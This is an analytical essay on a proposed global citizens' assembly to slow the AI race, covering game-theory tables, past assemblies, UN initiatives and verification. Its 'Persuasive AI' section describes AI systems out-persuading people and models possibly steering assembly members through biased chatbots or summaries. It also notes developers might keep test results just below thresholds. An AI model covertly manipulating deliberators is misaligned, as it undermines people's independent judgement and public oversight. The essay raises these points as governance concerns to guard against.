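Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home, so ending that race would also remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will leave too. In AI, the stag is enough time to make powerful systems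 safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Players in a stag hunt will hold back if they have good reason to believe that the others will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma someone has to punish the players who race.

### The game in numbers

Suppose two players each choose whether to pace themselves or race. The table shows what the first player gets. The numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

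| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The player paces | 4 | 0 |
| The player races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p is greater than two thirds. A government that is 60 per cent sure its rival will pace will still race, even though both would be better off if both paced.

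With more rivals, just one of them racing is enough to spoil the result. If n rivals decide independently and each paces with probability q, the probability that they all pace is qⁿ, which must exceed two thirds.

| Independent rivals | How reliable each must be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 9 | 96% |

If one enforceable law covered all four rivals, they would either all pace or all race. They would then count as a single rival, and the required reliability would fall from 90 to 67 per cent. National laws would therefore make an international slowdown easier too.

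Verification can make a player more confident that its rivals are pacing. It can also reduce how much a player loses if it paces and a rival races. Suppose inspectors notice quickly when a rival starts to race, so a player who paced can partly catch up and gets 1 instead of 0. Pacing with one rival is then better than racing if p exceeds a half.

However, this all depends on racing alone being worth less than pacing together. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3p on average, which is always more than the 4p from pacing. Each player then races even if certain that the other will pace, and both end up with 2 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust cannot solve. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make it a stag hunt again, and a penalty of more than 2 would make pacing the better choice whatever the other player did.

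In her August essay on AI governance, Landemore suggested that countries that refused to take part in global rules could be penalized by losing access to joint safety research and to preferential arrangements for chips and computing power. This would be a weak threat against the United States, which has great influence over who gets advanced chips.

The players' beliefs about the danger determine which game they are in. Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 5 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent values racing alone at 3.5, so it is in a stag hunt. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the government puts the chance below 20 per cent. At 5 per cent, for example, it values racing alone at 4.75.

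Landemore and Tang say a lone leader might ruin everyone, including itself, and they assume that the players see this danger. But President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering as well as "vicious competition". If both governments mean what they say, they may need better evidence of the danger before assurances about each other can help much.

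### What the assembly would do

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Verification has begun with the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit. But these evaluators work under agreements with the companies and judge them against thresholds the companies set, so they cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly that belonged to no side might be more credible.

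A witness of this kind could not replace inspectors, because a few hundred people chosen by lot cannot tell whether a distant data centre is training a forbidden model. But they could question the inspectors in public, ask for missing evidence, and say whether the answers convinced them.

Landemore's August essay describes in more detail how a global assembly might work, although the assembly in that essay would complete a constitution for AI, not set the pace of AI. It would come last, after the chatbot consultation and the online discussions. Local and national assemblies would send it their conclusions, and it could approve, change or replace the earlier drafts. The United Nations would convene it, and governments would provide official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results.

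She compares the resulting principles to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce them, but governments and campaigners could cite them, and violators would damage their reputations. She admits that many countries that signed the declaration violate it daily.

The August essay does not give the assembly's size, budget or method of selection. The two essays are also in some tension, because an assembly independent of national governments would have to rely on those governments for money and official status. Many countries could reduce this dependence by paying in advance into a fund that none of them controls.

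The assembly would need a narrower question than whether AI should slow down. In a Japanese television interview summarized in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang wants safe tools such as translation to keep accelerating, and would give them computing power now used by systems that nobody understands. An assembly could likewise decide which kinds of system to slow down and what evidence of safety would let them continue.

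The Effective Altruism Forum post *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* supports a similar division of labour. It describes assemblies as exceptionally well suited to judging what society values and how much risk it will accept for those values, but less suited to diagnosing an urgent technical problem.

### What earlier assemblies achieved

According to DemocracyNext, the OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies worldwide by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to infrastructure. Most advised a single government, and only a few have involved more than one country.

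| Assembly | Members | Time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion, 2016–2017 | 99 and a chair | 5 weekends | Voters removed the constitutional ban in 2018 |
| France, climate, 2019–2020 | 150 | 7 weekends over about 9 months | Parliament adopted some of 149 proposals, often in weaker form |
| European Citizens' Panels | About 2,000 in 10 panels | Several sessions each | Advice to the EU institutions |
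| Global climate assembly, 2021 | 100 | About 3 months, online | A declaration that bound nobody |
| Taiwan, fraudulent advertising, 2024 | 447 | 1 day, online | A law against the advertisements |

Ireland's assembly had a clear route to a decision because parliament could call a referendum. It did, and 66.4 per cent of voters supported the change. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the assembly's proposals "without filter" but later rejected or weakened many of them. In 2021, the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

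*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of using assemblies to oversee AI, cites the European panels as proof that citizens can deliberate successfully across a continent. The panels are good evidence that the method works in many languages, but they show little about how much power an assembly would have, because the EU institutions remained free to ignore their advice.

Taiwan's assembly is the most relevant to AI. Scammers were using AI-generated videos of celebrities such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do about the scams, and thousands of people volunteered. Organizers chose 447 of them by lot to match the population. They met in 44 online rooms of about ten people. Members had to persuade the others in their room before an idea could go further, as Tang explains in a transcript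 on SayIt.

The assembly proposed labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms pay for losses from deepfakes, and slowing down services that disobeyed. On a personal website, Tang reports that 85 per cent of members agreed, that a law passed with support from several parties, and that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94 per cent by 2025. Tang helped create the process, so is not a neutral judge of it. The fall does not show how much the assembly contributed, since parliament might have passed a similar law without it. The subject was easier than the pace of AI, because hardly anyone defends scam advertisements and a single parliament could act on them.

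A global assembly on AI would be cheap compared with AI development. The original budget for the French convention was about 5.4 million euros, or 36,000 euros per member. At that price, an assembly of 1,000 members would cost 36 million euros, less than half of what Leading the Future, the political group backed by AI investors, started with. Worldwide travel and translation would add to the cost.

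### The United Nations and the Citizens' Track

An assembly could be attached to some existing international structures. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) pointed to the 2021 climate assembly as a model for AI. In March 2025, organizers were still setting up a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, with climate as its first subject. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hope that it will later involve the public in decisions about AI.

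In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and other groups discuss AI but make no binding rules. It met in Geneva in July 2026. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organizations, wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of such meetings. The campaign published a white paper in 2026, held events in Geneva, and sent recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it began holding workshops, online and in the United States, to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

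A discussion paper from Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included a plan for partners in many places to hold local dialogues under a common framework and combine the results in a global report. Another option was an expert body that would pay existing assemblies to consider AI. Both would be easier to start than a new world assembly, but neither would produce a single group that rival governments could treat as a witness.

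The next UN Secretary-General could help or obstruct any of these plans. António Guterres, who has often called for human control of AI, is stepping down after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the choice of his successor as critical. The United States and China can each veto a candidate in the Security Council, so an assembly convened by the UN would not be fully independent of the two governments it was trying to influence.

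### Washington and Beijing could ignore it

No assembly could force either government to slow down. Its power would come mainly from public opinion, which already favours caution in several countries. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five American polls from 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A Politico poll in six Western countries found that about half of adults wanted a pause, from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) adds that many people in several of these countries would accept falling behind other states in return for safer AI.

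Trump rejected a slowdown anyway. An assembly could be more specific than a poll, for example by proposing a limit and giving reasons for it, but an unpopular decision does a president little political harm if voters care more about other issues. China's government does not have to win competitive elections.

An assembly could have real power over a single company. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas proposed adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the board's appointed members with one. This assembly could directly stop a dangerous project and would solve the problem of consent within OpenAI, but every other developer could continue the race.

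### Members from authoritarian states

If seats were drawn in proportion to population, China would get about 17 of every 100, India 18 and the United States 4. Organizers could hardly recruit people in China without the government's permission. The government might vet the candidates, or members might fear punishment for disagreeing with it.

If all 17 Chinese members voted as their government wished, a proposal they supported would need only 34 of the other 83 votes (41 per cent) to reach a majority. A two-thirds rule would raise this to 50 of the 83, but the 17 members could then block any proposal with the help of 17 others.

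The problem is worst for China, the country whose trust the assembly most needs. Leaving China out, or choosing Chinese people who live abroad, would prevent it, but Beijing would then have no reason to trust the assembly. Secret ballots and private discussions would protect dissenting members somewhat, if the government could not monitor their devices.

### Evidence and secrets

Whoever selects the assembly's evidence could steer its decision. AI companies hold most of the information about their models, and governments hold most of the information about military uses. The Cambridge board of 1976 could hear scientists on both sides of a largely public dispute. A global assembly would need a similar arrangement, in which supporters and opponents of a slowdown each choose some of the experts and members can call their own witnesses. It would also need evaluators who can publish without a company's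 consent. METR can do this at Anthropic, but SecureBio cannot.

Some evidence would have to stay secret. A detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen is an information hazard, and neither superpower would show its military projects to citizens of the other. Inspectors could examine such evidence and give the assembly short answers to questions fixed beforehand, such as whether anyone has trained a model above an agreed size. Members would have to trust the inspectors. Joint teams from both countries would be more credible, but the two governments would have to agree to them first, and by then they might not need the assembly as a witness.

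### Persuasive AI

An assembly on AI would also be an unusually good target for AI persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A few hundred members are far easier to influence than a whole electorate. In an evenly split assembly of 100, changing ten members' minds would create a 60–40 majority.

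The members might not notice. They would probably use chatbots at home to understand the evidence, and the companies behind those chatbots would have an interest in the outcome. Organizers could keep members' names private until the assembly ends, hold the main sessions in person, and record how the assembly's own software answers questions, but they could not control what members read at home.

The experiment does not show that the effect would survive weeks of discussion in which other members attack the same arguments. Deliberation might protect people better than ordinary campaigning does. Someone should test this before an assembly makes an irreversible decision. For instance, researchers could secretly give some volunteer groups a biased chatbot, compare their conclusions with those of other groups, and tell everyone afterwards.

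### Using AI to include more people

Any given person would have about a one in 8 million chance of sitting in a global assembly of 1,000. AI could let many more people take part by translating, moderating small groups and summarizing the discussions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents this as an answer to a long-standing weakness of assemblies, which have had to represent whole populations with tens or hundreds of members.

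Taiwan has gone furthest in trying this. Its 2024 assembly used AI to combine proposals from all 44 rooms on the same day, under Tang's rule that AI should only facilitate and leave persuasion to the members. UDN's *韓國瑜:嘗試在民主治理中導入AI 開啟更多可能性* reports that the Taiwan Foundation for Democracy more recently let AI agents lead a citizens' discussion on mobile phones in schools. The agents had to hear everyone fairly and track agreement and disagreement.

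Summarizing is hard to separate from persuading, however, because a summary that omits an awkward objection can change the result as much as an argument can. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading AI models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. A model might therefore make the world's views seem more alike, and more Western, than they are.

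She suggests having several models debate each other, which would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned. She also suggests reporting the results by region so that real disagreements remain visible. The debates would be a limited remedy because a few companies would still control all the models, and the models may share the same bias. Asking participants whether the summary matches what they meant would be a more direct check.

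The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes the focus on assemblies itself. It argues that researchers pay too much attention to random selection and deliberation and too little to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. The French convention supports this criticism. Its members went home after nine months, and the government could then weaken their proposals. A party, union or campaign that had adopted those proposals would still have been there to object. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang partly answers this criticism by proposing to connect a global assembly with regional meetings and open online discussion, so that many people outside the assembly have a stake in its result.

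### Eightfold growth in a year

Assemblies are slow, and AI changes while they meet. A common measure of progress is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR measures this mainly with software tasks. Recent estimates, including one by Anthropic, suggest that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) in m months.

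| Time from first meeting to decision | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 9 months, like the French convention | 4.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times |
| 18 months | 23 times |

If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, models that could complete a one-week task when a year-long assembly began could complete an eight-week task when it ended. The members would be making rules for more capable models than the ones they had studied. Even if doubling took seven months, as it did on average between 2019 and 2025, the length would more than triple in a year.

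Landemore accepts that there may be too little time for a full global process, so she would start with a quick consultation through chatbots. Another answer is a standing assembly, such as Frazier's proposed council with its two-year terms. Its members would already know the subject, so they could meet within weeks of an important development, when the task length had grown by perhaps a fifth. But lobbyists would have two years to get to know the members, who would also become less typical of the public as they learned. Replacing a third of the members every few months would limit both effects without losing all the experience.

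The assembly could also agree on thresholds in advance, like the early-warning signs that Cremer and Whittlestone recommend. It would need to decide what should happen when a model reaches a threshold, but not predict when that will be. However, models may pass a threshold close to current abilities before the assembly finishes. If they start with one-week tasks, they will pass a four-week threshold after eight months and a 26-week threshold after about 19 months. A year-long assembly would need to set thresholds at least eight times the starting task length.

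The proposal would also need to specify what happens between the warning and the next decision. If training continues until the assembly meets, the decision may come too late. An automatic stop would make a slow assembly safer, but it could delay useful medicines and would give developers a strong incentive to keep their test results just below the threshold. An automatic pause that ends after a few weeks unless the assembly extends it would limit the delay caused by a false alarm.

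### Agreements between governments

Governments could also negotiate a slower pace without asking a citizens' assembly. They can pass binding laws, open data centres to inspectors and restrict the sale of chips. Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

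In the stag hunt, such talks could help each side judge whether the other would hold back. But a channel for incidents is more likely to reveal that an experiment has gone wrong than that a secret one has begun, and it gives neither country the right to inspect the other. Amodei's plan also limits trust. Eunews points out that he would slow American companies only as far as their lead over China allows, so Chinese officials have little reason to see the plan as a joint effort to set the pace.

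The two governments also speak only for themselves. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September, no one from civil society or the Global South spoke except member states' representatives, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The article criticises the meeting for not considering a proposal from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries. These countries want common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

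These middle powers cannot order an American or Chinese company to stop training. They can set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, and some have more leverage. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. IPS Journal points out that governments have created international bodies quickly before, such as the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force cannot fine a country, but banks become wary of countries on its lists, so many governments change their laws to get off them. But the United States supported that effort from the start, and an agency for AI might have to work without US support.

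The same countries could pay for a citizens' assembly and promise to apply its safety thresholds in their own markets. They could begin without permission from Washington or Beijing. At the French price, an assembly of 1,000 people would cost each country less than 2 million euros.
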